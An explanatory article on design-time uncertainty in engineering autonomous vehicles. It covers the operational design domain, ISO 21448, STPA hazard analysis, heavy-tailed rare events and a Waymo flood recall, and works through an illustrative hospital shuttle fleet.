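# Design-time uncertainty in the engineering of autonomous systems

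## What designers know beforehand and what operators learn later

An autonomous system is a machine that acts in the world without continuous human control, such as a driverless car or a drone that plans its own route. Design time is the period in which engineers specify, build and test the system. Design-time uncertainty is whatever they do not know during that period about the places, people and events the system will meet and how it will react to them. Operation, called run time in software engineering, is the period in which the system is in service. The operator is the person or organisation that runs it then, such as a pilot, a taxi company or a hospital.

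According to *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), engineers rely on historical data and expert knowledge at design time, while the running system gives operators new observations. Much of the difficulty of building autonomous systems comes from having to decide how they will behave before those observations exist.

### A hospital shuttle service

Suppose a hospital runs 20 driverless shuttles on its campus. They have a top speed of 25 km/h and run 12 hours a day at an average of 15 km/h. Each shuttle therefore covers 180 km a day, and the fleet covers 3,600 km a day, or about 1.3 million km a year. The manufacturer's engineers are the designers and the hospital is the operator. The hospital's staff know that one campus road closes when an air ambulance lands, but the designers do not.

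The manufacturer must define the shuttles' operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they are designed to function, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. This is required by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The vehicle must detect when those conditions no longer hold and bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The manufacturer sets the ODD without knowing about the air ambulance.

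Validation means showing that a system is safe and suitable in real use. This is harder than showing that it meets its specification, because the specification may be incomplete. For example, a shuttle could follow its specified route perfectly and still turn into a closed road. Under University of York guidance, developers should show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

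The safety case is the document that gathers all this. In *Safety Case*, the UK Ministry of Defence defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A good case for the shuttles on one campus therefore proves little about shuttles on another. A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 and built it around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

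### Héder's design-time knowledge gap

In 2020 the philosopher Mihály Héder introduced the term "design-time knowledge gap" for the difference between what designers can know beforehand and what someone can know in the situation. He started from the Moral Machine, an online survey by the MIT Media Lab that had gathered over 40 million answers. It asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash: the young or the old, a doctor or a criminal, a human or a dog. Each question offers two outcomes, both certain. Héder objected that engineering teams never face a question of that form.

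He argues that because an autonomous system removes the human driver, who could see a situation and decide in it, every moral decision that driving involves must be made earlier, at design time. But designers can foresee or simulate only some situations, because the future environment is partly opaque to them. The system they are building is partly opaque to them too. He concludes that they have to decide without the knowledge the decisions require.

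Héder focuses mostly on the opacity of the system, which is the less obvious half of the problem. A car that uses machine learning can only estimate what is in a scene, and the probabilities come from data that early buyers of such cars supplied in the countries where they live. Computers slow down when they overheat, so a car may recognise the same scene better when its processor is cooler. A mathematical proof about the software holds only while the hardware works properly, yet the software can steer the car into surroundings that damage the hardware.

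Héder also imagined two autonomous cars, identical except that one is bright yellow and the other pale grey. In his thought experiment, the grey car has more accidents involving pedestrians because they notice it less easily. The design documents do not distinguish the two cars, so nobody designing them would have treated colour as a safety matter. Grey cars with human drivers may have the same defect, but Héder thought it stays hidden because people focus on the driver after an accident. When there is no driver, colour becomes the designer's problem, along with an unknown number of other physical details.

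From this Héder concluded that responsibility, too, seems to fall back on the designers, since no user is left to carry it. This is the weakest step in his argument, because his premises show that the driver has gone but do not establish that the designer inherits the driver's blame. Porter (2021), in a thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, argues by contrast that responsibility requires control and knowledge, and that the humans involved in an unforeseen harm may have had too little of either. Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, adds that designers are causally distant from outcomes and that large teams dilute agency. The ignorance Héder describes is therefore a common reason for excusing designers. Regulators are still dividing up the duties, and a list of UN working documents at GlobalAutoRegs includes a European Commission proposal of 2 October 2026 to split operational and design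 responsibilities between operators and manufacturers.

### What designers have that operators lack

Héder found that designers know less about a situation than a person on the spot would. But designers have months to think about it. A person at the wheel of a shuttle would know a great deal about the scene but have almost no time to think, because at 25 km/h the shuttle covers about 7 metres every second.

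They can also pool experience. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company draws on all those miles and on tens of billions more in simulation. The hospital's fleet would need about 245 years to drive 200 million miles. In simulation, engineers can also stage situations their vehicles have never encountered. Waymo (2026) has built a model that generates artificial camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data for scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Its engineers can also rerun a recorded drive to find out what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding, whereas a driver in the situation gets only one attempt.

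These are Waymo's accounts of its own product, but they include admissions against its interest. Waymo concedes that nobody can find every edge case, and that driving without a human reveals situations that simulation might oversimplify. None of those miles were driven past the hospital's landing site. Pooled data are good for learning about events that are common, or rare but spread across many places, while the people who work at a site are usually a better source on what is peculiar to it.

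The designers might do better than the operator in the case of the grey car. If they thought to record colour, they could detect its effect in records from thousands of vehicles in several colours, which a hospital with 20 shuttles in one colour could not do.

Designers can make some moral decisions without foreseeing the particular situations in which they will apply. The European Commission has in effect settled the Moral Machine's questions by rule. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, an automated driving system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics or prioritize those inside the vehicle over those outside.

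### Does every decision happen at design time?

Héder's premise that every moral decision must happen at design time is too strong, although some objections to it are better than others. One objection is that software updates allow the design to be revised after deployment. The European regulation obliges manufacturers to support updates, and the UN rules of 2026 also require them to keep monitoring and reporting performance after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). What the hospital learns this month can therefore shape next month's software, but the update comes too late for anyone hurt in the incident that prompted it.

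Monitors on board a vehicle work during operation, but they still depend on judgements engineers made beforehand. Waymo, for example, has a separate layer of software that checks each path its driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block the path. Engineers chose in advance what this layer checks.

The European Commission allows for an operator on board, or for remote staff who answer a vehicle's requests without driving it. Either may, for example, confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed. But the vehicle must be standing still, so this brings back human judgement only when the situation can wait.

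Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, rejecting the idea that designers should settle all ethical choices in advance. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation law sets hard limits on what it may do, but within those limits the right balance between collecting good data, protecting the neighbours' privacy and not disturbing wildlife varies with the season and the people concerned. They want designers to specify how the system gathers and revises such preferences in operation, rather than the preferences themselves. This is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that it works. Héder could also reply that writing the rules of revision is one more design decision. That is true, but it requires less foresight, because designers can decide how the system should find out what the neighbours want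 without knowing the answer beforehand.

Whenever a vehicle has no time to consult a person before acting, it relies on what its designers gave it, and they had not seen the situation.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Designers can lack knowledge in several ways, which call for different remedies. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a 2020 paper by Gansch and Adee, two researchers at the German engineering company Bosch, uses an imaginary universe of only two planets to distinguish three of them.

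An observer can predict where the planets will be by applying Newton's laws, which give every future position exactly once the starting positions and velocities are known. The observer can also watch for a long time, count how often each planet appears in each region, and use the resulting probabilities. Both are legitimate models of the same universe. In the second model, a planet's position at a given moment is a matter of chance even if the probabilities are exactly right. This chance variation within a model is called aleatory uncertainty, and more observation will not remove it as long as the observer keeps that model.

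Epistemic uncertainty is a known lack of knowledge about the model. The observer estimates probabilities from a finite number of sightings, so the estimates differ somewhat from the true values, and each new sighting narrows the difference. A Newtonian model that treats planets as points has the same kind of uncertainty if the planets turn out to be lumpy, because the observer would then need to know how their mass is distributed.

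Then the planets move in a way that neither model allows, because there is a third planet. Until then, the observer had ontological uncertainty, which is ignorance of something the model leaves out. The observer has to build a new model with three planets, since better measurement of the two known ones would not have removed this uncertainty.

Gansch and Adee admit that the line between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred, and suggest surprise as a rough guide. Because they attach uncertainty to models and not to the world, the same event can also involve different kinds of uncertainty for different people. The closed road is an ontological uncertainty for the shuttles' designers, like the third planet, but for the hospital it is a familiar event that happens at irregular times, which is a mild aleatory uncertainty. A conversation with the hospital would make it aleatory for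 the designers too.

Their engineering example quantifies the distinction. A camera system sorts objects into cars, pedestrians or "none". The designers assume that 60% of the objects it meets are cars and 30% are pedestrians, and they reserve 10% for things they have not thought of. They also assume that the system returns "none" for 4.5% of cars and pedestrians and for 70% of unknown objects. Among 1,000 objects, about 40 cars and pedestrians and 70 unknown objects come out as "none", so nearly two thirds of the "none" results are objects missing from the model. An engineer who saw many such results in service would have good reason to look at them. Reserving the 10% reminds designers that unknown objects exist, but the figure is assumed rather than measured. If they reserved 1% instead, unknown objects would make up only about 14% of the "none" results.

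Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* keeps only the aleatory and epistemic types of uncertainty and adds a separate scale of awareness, from knowing that one lacks knowledge, through not being aware of the lack, to being unable to become aware of it. The last level is useful because asking the right question closes some gaps but not others. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 186 studies of machines in which software controls physical processes, and found that uncertainty arises during development, testing and operation. Only 16 of the studies dealt with whether results from design or simulation still hold in the real world. That count reflects what researchers chose to study, which may not be where the uncertainty is greatest.

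### Four responses

Gansch and Adee group the remedies under four headings, which they adapted from older work on faults in computers.

Designers can prevent uncertainty by choosing simple structures whose parts behave in well-known ways, or by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), for example by keeping a shuttle on a campus so that it never has to handle a motorway. Gansch and Adee would try prevention first because it makes further measures unnecessary, although each restriction also limits what the system can be used for.

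Engineers remove uncertainty by analysing the design for gaps during development, and by observing the system in the field and updating it after release. They tolerate uncertainty by accepting that some unknowns will remain and trying to keep them from doing harm, for instance with overlapping sensors that have different weaknesses, or with software that can detect its own uncertainty. They forecast uncertainty by estimating how much remains, so that someone can decide whether to release the product.

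None of the four is enough alone. The shuttles work in an open context, an environment whose relevant features nobody can list completely in advance, so prevention and removal before release will always leave some uncertainty. Tolerance has to handle the rest, but Gansch and Adee think it copes badly with ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know. A second camera will not help a shuttle whose software cannot represent a road that closes for a helicopter. Gansch and Adee put more trust in removal during use for this kind of uncertainty, so some of the learning must happen with the public already on the road.

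The responses also suggest a rough order for the designers' work. First they look for what the design has left out. They then limit the conditions of use and the demands they make on people, and decide what to leave for the system or a person to settle later. Next they test the system and estimate what the tests have missed. After handing it over with their assumptions written down, they look for omissions again, now with the hospital's help.

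## Finding what the design does not yet account for

Engineers can look for omissions in a design by starting with the surroundings and asking what might make the system behave badly, or by starting with the system's commands and asking when each would do harm. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, provides a structure for the whole search. It suggests several methods, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts with the commands.

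### Hazards in a vehicle with no fault

The older standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, on the assumption that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) drops that assumption, because a vehicle without faults can still behave dangerously if it cannot perceive something or if its specification is incomplete. The standard calls these weaknesses functional insufficiencies. Examples are a sensor with too short a range and a specification that omits an uncommon road sign.

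A functional insufficiency does no harm until some circumstance, which ISO calls a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The system's poor recognition is the insufficiency, and whatever made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition. People can also create the triggering condition, for instance by switching on a highway function in a town, where the vehicle then misses a stop sign.

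The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. For the designers of the hospital shuttles, a helicopter landing that closes a campus road starts out as unknown and hazardous. Once the hospital mentions it, the scenario is known and hazardous. If the engineers then make the shuttles wait until the road reopens, it becomes known and safe. Other unknown scenarios need no action because the shuttles would already handle them well.

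Developers should change the design to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, and use statistical testing to show that the unknown ones pose little enough risk. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of each group is the number of scenarios in it, not the amount of risk they pose. A shuttle moving off with something caught in its door is a single scenario, but it could occur at every stop, so it may matter more than a thousand strange events that never happen on the campus. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) observes that the standard offers no method for measuring the size of the hazardous group.

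Reichenbächer and colleagues add that triggering conditions usually depend on the scenario. Crutches are uncommon among bus passengers overall but common at a hospital stop. An engineer who multiplied the number of departures by the share of the whole population on crutches would underestimate how often a crutch is in the way.

### The loop of analysis and redesign

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard's procedure clause by clause. Engineers write a specification, identify the hazardous behaviours the vehicle could show, and decide how much remaining risk would be acceptable. They may set a behaviour aside only if every hazard it leads to is generally controllable or harmless. Needless hard braking would stay on the shuttles' list, because a standing patient could fall. The analysis also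 extends beyond the operational design domain.

The engineers then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If they find something that requires a change, they revise the design and start again from the specification. They do this even for a small change, because a remedy can create hazards of its own. For example, if the revised design makes the shuttles stop wherever they are when a helicopter approaches, one might stop in the path of the medical team running to meet the helicopter, which the original design would not have caused.

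When the design seems to need no more changes, the engineers plan their tests and evaluate the known scenarios. They look for unknown scenarios by exploring real traffic and running long fleet tests. An annex to the standard gives an example of how to calculate the distance for these tests. Finally, the engineers argue that the vehicle is ready for release. Before release, they must also define how they will monitor it in service, since a newly discovered hazard or a change in traffic rules can reopen the analysis.

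*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the standard still assumes developers can make the specification complete enough before deployment. Monitoring only partly addresses this objection, because corrections made after deployment cannot help people who have already been hurt.

### When is a command unsafe?

Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to show that a search for broken parts can miss a gap in the requirements. As the lander descended, its legs unfolded as planned. Sensors in the footpads detected the vibration, which was within the design limits, and briefly signalled a touchdown, as the design required. The computer shut down the engines, as specified, and the lander fell to the surface at about 80 km/h. No requirement stopped the software from cutting the engines without an active landing indication.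 The safety assessors had relied on methods that trace failures, and they overlooked the gap.

Gaps like this are easy to miss because each requirement looks sensible on its own. Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng give an example from cars in *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems*. Under one requirement, the cruise control must switch off and alert the driver if it cannot keep a safe distance, but no requirement specifies whether the lane-keeping function should switch off too.

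The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next, they draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. They then ask when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect.

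A shuttle leaving a stop illustrates the third step. *WATonoBus* (2023) describes a real autonomous shuttle whose developers used STPA and whose software treats boarding and merging back into traffic as separate tasks. A departure therefore depends on both the doorway and the road. Suppose the hospital shuttles' analysts have listed three hazards: moving with an obstructed doorway, coming too close to people or vehicles, and blocking an emergency route. They now check the command "depart" against the four ways a command can be unsafe.

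| Type of unsafe command | Example at the stop | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | It does not give "depart" while an ambulance needs the space | Blocked emergency route |
| The controller gives it | It gives "depart" while a passenger's crutch is in the doorway | Obstructed doorway |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It gives "depart" five seconds after checking the road, when a cyclist has drawn level | Too close to people or vehicles |
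| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | This does not apply to a single "depart" signal, but a continuous "accelerate" command could stop while the shuttle is halfway into the lane | Too close to people or vehicles |

The "depart" command is harmless most of the time and becomes unsafe only in certain contexts. Analysts should describe the real situation, such as a crutch in the doorway, rather than the controller's mistaken belief that the doorway is clear. That belief is a possible cause, which they examine in the fourth step. They should keep the crutch on the list even if the door already has a sensor, because analysts using STPA assume the worst case, in which the sensor does not work.

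The unsafe command can be restated as a requirement that the controller must not give "depart" while anything is in the doorway. To find causes, Thomas separates cases in which the controller receives correct information from those in which it does not. The sensor might detect the crutch, but the software might ignore the warning after three attempts to close the door, which calls for a different rule in the software. Or the crutch might be too thin for the sensor to detect, which calls for a better sensor. In this second case, the crutch is what ISO 21448 terms a triggering condition.

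The *STPA Handbook* describes the four types of unsafe command as provably complete, but analysts have to supply the contexts from what they know. An analyst who has never watched patients board a bus could fill in every row of the table without considering crutches. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) applies STPA to a train's door controller and models only the states relevant to the safety of its commands, so someone has to judge beforehand which ones are relevant.

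Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, stress that STPA contributes little to finding hazards, because analysts must list them at the start. They applied the method to one hazard of a driverless vehicle, getting too close to pedestrians. They named two behaviours that could cause it, failing to stop and steering out of the lane, and derived 14 unsafe commands. If they had forgotten one of the behaviours, the commands that cause it would have been missing from every later step.

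The shuttles' analysts could make the same mistake. If they had not listed a blocked emergency route as a hazard, a shuttle waiting too long at a stop would look like a punctuality problem. The handbook advises analysts to reconsider their list of hazards when they find a worrying command that matches none of them. That helps only if somebody finds the command worrying, and a nurse is more likely than a software engineer to realize that a waiting shuttle could hold up an ambulance.

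### Why the search cannot finish

Any boundary that designers draw around the relevant features of an open context may be in the wrong place. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, go further and call every such boundary "inherently wrong", because anything physically possible can happen. They accept that designers still need one, since a specification has to be finite. Even for a highway, a fairly simple environment, designers might leave out cyclists because the law forbids them there. The colour of Héder's grey car presents the same difficulty, but as a feature of the vehicle itself.

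This problem also arises without machine learning. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the uncertainty of an open context affects conventional and learned systems alike.

Ordinary features can also combine in ways that change what a vehicle should do. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a 2026 essay by the self-driving safety engineer Koopman, compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. In the other, a construction worker is holding the sign, and the car should wait until the worker turns it round.

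Designers cannot feasibly list all such combinations. A scene with 30 features, each either present or absent, has about 1.07 billion possible combinations. The hospital's 20 shuttles spend a total of about 315 million seconds a year in service. Even if every one of those seconds brought a new combination, the shuttles would need 3.4 years to encounter them all, or about 3,500 years with 40 features. Most combinations make no difference to how a shuttle should drive, but designers do not know in advance which ones do.

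The surroundings also change after the analysts have described them. Marko and colleagues mention new traffic signs and new rules, and Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 2* warns that a model will drift from reality if nobody updates it. Some changes are local and brief, such as the foot races, Halloween and the chaos near schools on the first day of term that Koopman lists. A hospital might move its main entrance during six months of building work, turning a quiet stop into the busiest on the campus.

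The system itself causes some of the changes. Ramirez and colleagues list, as one source of uncertainty, actions by a system that alter its environment in ways nobody anticipated. For example, hospital staff may learn that the shuttles always stop for pedestrians and start walking out in front of them. ISO notes that overconfidence in a system can lead people to misuse it. Designers can guess at such reactions but can't observe them until the shuttles arrive.

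### Koopman's heavy-tail calculation

There may also be too many rare events to find by testing. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle meets one unsafe surprise per million miles on average, so its developers record about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles of testing.

In the first world, 100 kinds of surprise each occur once per 100 million miles, and the developers see each kind about ten times. If the events are independent, the chance that they miss a particular kind is about 1 in 22,000, so they almost certainly find all 100 and, with luck, can fix them all.

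In the second world there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The chance of seeing a particular kind during the test is only about 1%, so the developers find roughly 1,000 kinds and about 99,000 remain. If they fix every kind they have found, perfectly and without introducing new problems, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to about 1.01 million.

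The hospital's fleet drives about 820,000 miles a year. At the rate in Koopman's example, it would encounter a surprise about every 447 days before the fixes. A billion miles of testing and the resulting fixes would lengthen that interval by about five days, to 452.

Distributions like the second are called heavy-tailed, because very rare events together account for much of the risk. The two worlds are illustrations, and it would take data to determine which one real roads resemble more. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the next slide, and real surprises are unlikely to be equally rare. The test records would give some indication, because the same 100 kinds of surprise keep coming back in the first world, while almost every surprise in the second is new. Statisticians can use such repetitions to estimate how much remains unseen.

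### Can learned systems handle cases nobody listed?

In Koopman's second world, fixing one kind of surprise does not help with any other. This might be too pessimistic for systems that use machine learning, because they do not need a separate rule for every case. A car that has learned to drive round a fallen branch may also drive round a fallen ladder.

How much testing helps depends on how many other kinds of surprise each fix prevents. Suppose the 100,000 kinds belong to 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one member of a family fixes the rest. Each family then causes a surprise once per billion miles on average. A billion test miles would reveal about 63% of the families, and fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises to about 2.7 million miles. With only 100 families of 1,000 kinds each, testing would find nearly all of them, as in the first world.

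The most impressive evidence for generalisation is probably Waymo's record of more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Its cars must have met many situations that no engineer had listed. But the total does not show how much of this success came from generalising rather than from broad training data, hand-written checks or remote staff. Nolte and colleagues mention one theoretical reason for hope, which is that a learned model with enough parameters, a suitable structure and sufficient training can closely approximate any relationship between inputs and outputs. They also say that the same flexibility can cause a slight change in the input to alter the output significantly.

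In a 2026 essay, Koopman doubts that companies can collect enough rare events, or that training on a known problem always fixes it. He cites a March 2026 WIRED article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one learned system handles everything from the sensor data to the driving, but he calls this speculation.

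One company's trouble with school buses casts doubt on the assumption, in both of Koopman's worlds, that developers can fix whatever they find. It cannot show how learned systems handle rare events in general, because it involves only one company and school buses are common. A better test of generalisation would be to leave whole categories of situation out of the training data and measure how many of them the vehicle handles safely.

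Even a system that generalises well will sometimes fail, so it needs to recognise situations it cannot handle. The 2018 post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* called for vehicles that can detect surprises. Koopman considers this problem unsolved because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

### Signs of an incomplete search

One warning sign is a list of hazards copied from an earlier product. Graubohm and colleagues accept that makers of well-established systems may already know all the relevant hazards, but say researchers are still working out how to identify them for automated driving. Suppose the shuttles' manufacturer began with the list for an ordinary minibus. A minibus driver tells passengers to hold on, notices when someone faints and moves out of the way of an ambulance. The old list may not mention any of this, because the driver handled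 it. The list is a reasonable place to start, but if the analysts have added nothing specific to a driverless vehicle or a hospital, they probably have not looked very hard.

An analysis can also be too narrow when analysts include only causes they already know about. Graubohm and colleagues find this weakness in ISO 21448's example of STPA, which lists causal factors without developing full scenarios. They think this could greatly reduce the number of triggering conditions analysts find.

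After an incident, the phrase "edge case" is a sign that the design may have a gap. Koopman complains that companies use it to suggest that an event was too rare to matter. He proposes that it should mean anything missing from or under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. Heavy parkas would be an edge case for a car trained only in summer. A rare event can also be severe enough to need attention, and he wants companies to fix a problem the first time they see it, even if nobody was hurt.

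Koopman adds that, unless equipment was defective, any mistake by an automated vehicle is by definition an edge case. If so, calling a mistake an edge case neither explains nor excuses it. If a shuttle drove into the road closed for the helicopter, the manufacturer might truthfully report that its data contained no similar event. But the hospital's staff could have told the manufacturer, if anyone had asked them, that the road closes every time the air ambulance lands.

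## Defining the conditions in which the system may operate

Once designers know that a condition is hazardous, they can change the system to cope with it or prohibit the system from operating in it. They record the result in the operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, allows an ODD to include limits on weather, place, time of day, traffic and road features. Because an ODD describes the vehicle rather than the place, a better sensor could change the shuttles' ODD even if the campus stayed the same.

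### How to write an ODD

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a vocabulary for operating conditions in three groups. Scenery is anything that stays in place, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces, roadworks, traffic lights and movable bridges. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

Designers choose the conditions that matter and give each a permitted range. ASAM, a standards association of car makers, suppliers and research institutes, wants every situation to fall clearly inside or outside the operational design domain. "Light rain" is therefore too vague unless the designers also give a figure in millimetres per hour.

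Designers must also decide whether the operational design domain (ODD) includes conditions it does not mention. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes a restrictive ODD, which includes only what it lists, from a permissive one, which includes everything except what it lists. ASAM recommends restrictive ODDs as the general default. If designers fail to foresee a condition, a restrictive ODD at least makes clear that the vehicle was not designed for it.

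Here is a restrictive ODD for the hospital shuttles:

1. Roads: paved campus roads and stops on the manufacturer's map, except any road the hospital has closed.
2. Surface: dry or wet, with standing water up to 5 cm deep and no snow or ice.
3. Weather: rain up to 4 mm/h, gusts up to 60 km/h and visibility of at least 50 metres.
4. Time: 07:00 to 19:00, with street lights on after dark.
5. Other road users: pedestrians, wheelchair users, cyclists, cars, buses and ambulances, in traffic of up to 30 km/h.
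6. Shuttle: speeds up to 25 km/h, with a working data link to the hospital's control room.

The exception in line 1 exists only because somebody asked the hospital about its roads. The exception also depends on line 6, since a shuttle receives notice of road closures over the data link.

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, a 2025 framework for farm machinery, explicitly excludes any condition that an ODD does not mention, but includes all unmentioned varieties of the conditions it does mention. By this rule, a porter pushing a bed across the road is outside the ODD because line 5 does not mention the bed, but "pedestrians" includes children, people on crutches and someone who has just fainted in the road. A restrictive ODD can therefore still allow many cases within each condition it lists, and designers should check whether they mean everything that each word covers.

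In 2025, ASAM published OpenODD 1.0.0, a machine-readable format for ODDs. Software can use such a format to check whether a test scenario falls inside the ODD, but not whether the designers forgot to consider something relevant, such as beds.

### Comparing the ODD with the place

The target operational domain is the set of conditions in which people will expect the system to work. For the shuttles, these are the conditions on the campus. The hospital could describe them without knowing anything about the vehicles, and a city council could do the same for its streets before buying a shuttle service.

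ISO 34503 is confusing about how the operational design domain (ODD) relates to the target domain. It says that the target domain will often be larger than the ODD, then that the ODD should generally cover the whole target domain, and finally that either may be larger. The sensible reading is that the ODD should ideally cover the whole target domain, and that designers need additional safety measures wherever it doesn't.

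The conditions a system can handle and those in the place where it would operate may overlap only partly. ASAM compares an imaginary city with an imaginary automated car. The city has cyclists, dense traffic, fog and snow, none of which the car can handle. The car can cope with lorries, but the city has none. Other traffic there moves at up to 60 km/h and the car at no more than 50, though the car may still cope with faster traffic around it. ASAM concludes that the car must not drive itself in that city.

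ISO's definition of a target domain does not require frequencies, but designers need them to work out how often the vehicle will reach its limits. Each shuttle is in service for 4,380 hours a year. Suppose the hospital's records give these figures:

| Condition during service hours | Hours a year | Effect under the six-line ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Rain above 4 mm/h | 130 | All shuttles stop |
| Snow or ice | 45 | All shuttles stop |
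| Road closed for a helicopter, 150 times for 20 minutes | 50 | Shuttles avoid that road |

If the rain and snow never coincide, the fleet stops for 175 hours a year, or 4% of its service time. The helicopter closes the road for less total time than the rain stops the fleet, but about three times a week. The shuttles will meet that boundary often, so the designers should make sure they handle it well.

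### What a narrow domain costs

Designers do not need to understand in detail the conditions they exclude, but the system cannot be used in those conditions. If it rains at all in 400 of the shuttles' service hours each year, excluding all rain would remove the equivalent of 33 days of service. Patients would still have to cross the campus, some of them on crutches along wet roads, so part of the risk would move from shuttle travel to walking.

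A conditional limit can be a better compromise. ASAM gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 80 km/h normally but only at 40 km/h in heavy fog. The shuttles' designers could set a similar limit for rain.

Suppose a shuttle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, gentle enough for standing passengers. Its stopping distance is its speed multiplied by the reaction time, plus its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 25 km/h, or 6.9 metres per second, this is about 19.5 metres. If rain of 4 to 10 mm/h cuts the distance at which the shuttle reliably detects a pedestrian to 12 metres, the shuttle cannot stop in time at that speed, but at 19 km/h it needs just under 12 metres.

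The designers could therefore permit operation in rain of up to 10 mm/h at, say, 15 km/h, which leaves about 4 metres to spare. If only 10 of the 130 wet hours exceed 10 mm/h, the hospital regains 120 hours of service. But the designers then have to find out how well the sensors work in heavier rain, which they did not need to know under the simpler limit.

### Does an ODD only close the world on paper?

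A shuttle could satisfy all six lines and still meet something its designers never considered. The list is finite and the campus is an open context, so one could object that the ODD only appears to close it. ISO 34503 states that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the target domain. According to ASAM, an ODD can likewise be complete only relative to a chosen vocabulary.

A restrictive ODD, which excludes everything unlisted, may make the problem worse, because a manufacturer can respond to any strange accident by pointing out that the vehicle was not designed for those conditions. Even if true, this does not help the person who was hit. The wording changes what the shuttle does only if the shuttle can detect that it has met something unlisted.

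The usual reply is that an operational design domain (ODD) makes assumptions checkable. Engineers can test the vehicle inside, outside and at the edge of the stated conditions, and a buyer can compare those conditions with the site. This holds for the conditions on the list. For conditions the list omits, the main benefit is that other people can read the ODD and question it. A porter who read line 5 might ask about beds, but couldn't do so if the same assumption were only implicit in a pedestrian detector's training data.

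An operational design domain (ODD) cannot account for every condition a system might meet, but this is a reason to show the list of conditions to more people rather than to do without one. Even a well-chosen limit can fail if the vehicle cannot detect it, if nothing enforces it, or if the system later moves somewhere else.

### Floodwater and Waymo's recall

Cameras and lidar can detect the surface of floodwater, but its depth depends on the road underneath. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems.

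The filing does not explain why the car continued. The car may have misjudged the depth, or it may have had no rule requiring it to stop when the depth was uncertain. The second explanation seems more likely, because the car had already identified the water as potentially impassable. Designers still have to decide what the vehicle should do when it cannot measure a condition.

Waymo's published ODD for California does not mention floodwater. *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) lists all road types, all speed limits and "all rain, fog, and other conditions", and excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road. Apart from its geographical boundary, this ODD is close to a permissive one, which would include floodwater by default. The letter does not show which limits applied in Texas, and Waymo reserves the right to impose tighter limits at particular times.

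On the day of the incident, Waymo tightened the limits as an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This replaced a limit based on the water itself, which the cars could not reliably apply, with one based on where and when flooding was likely.

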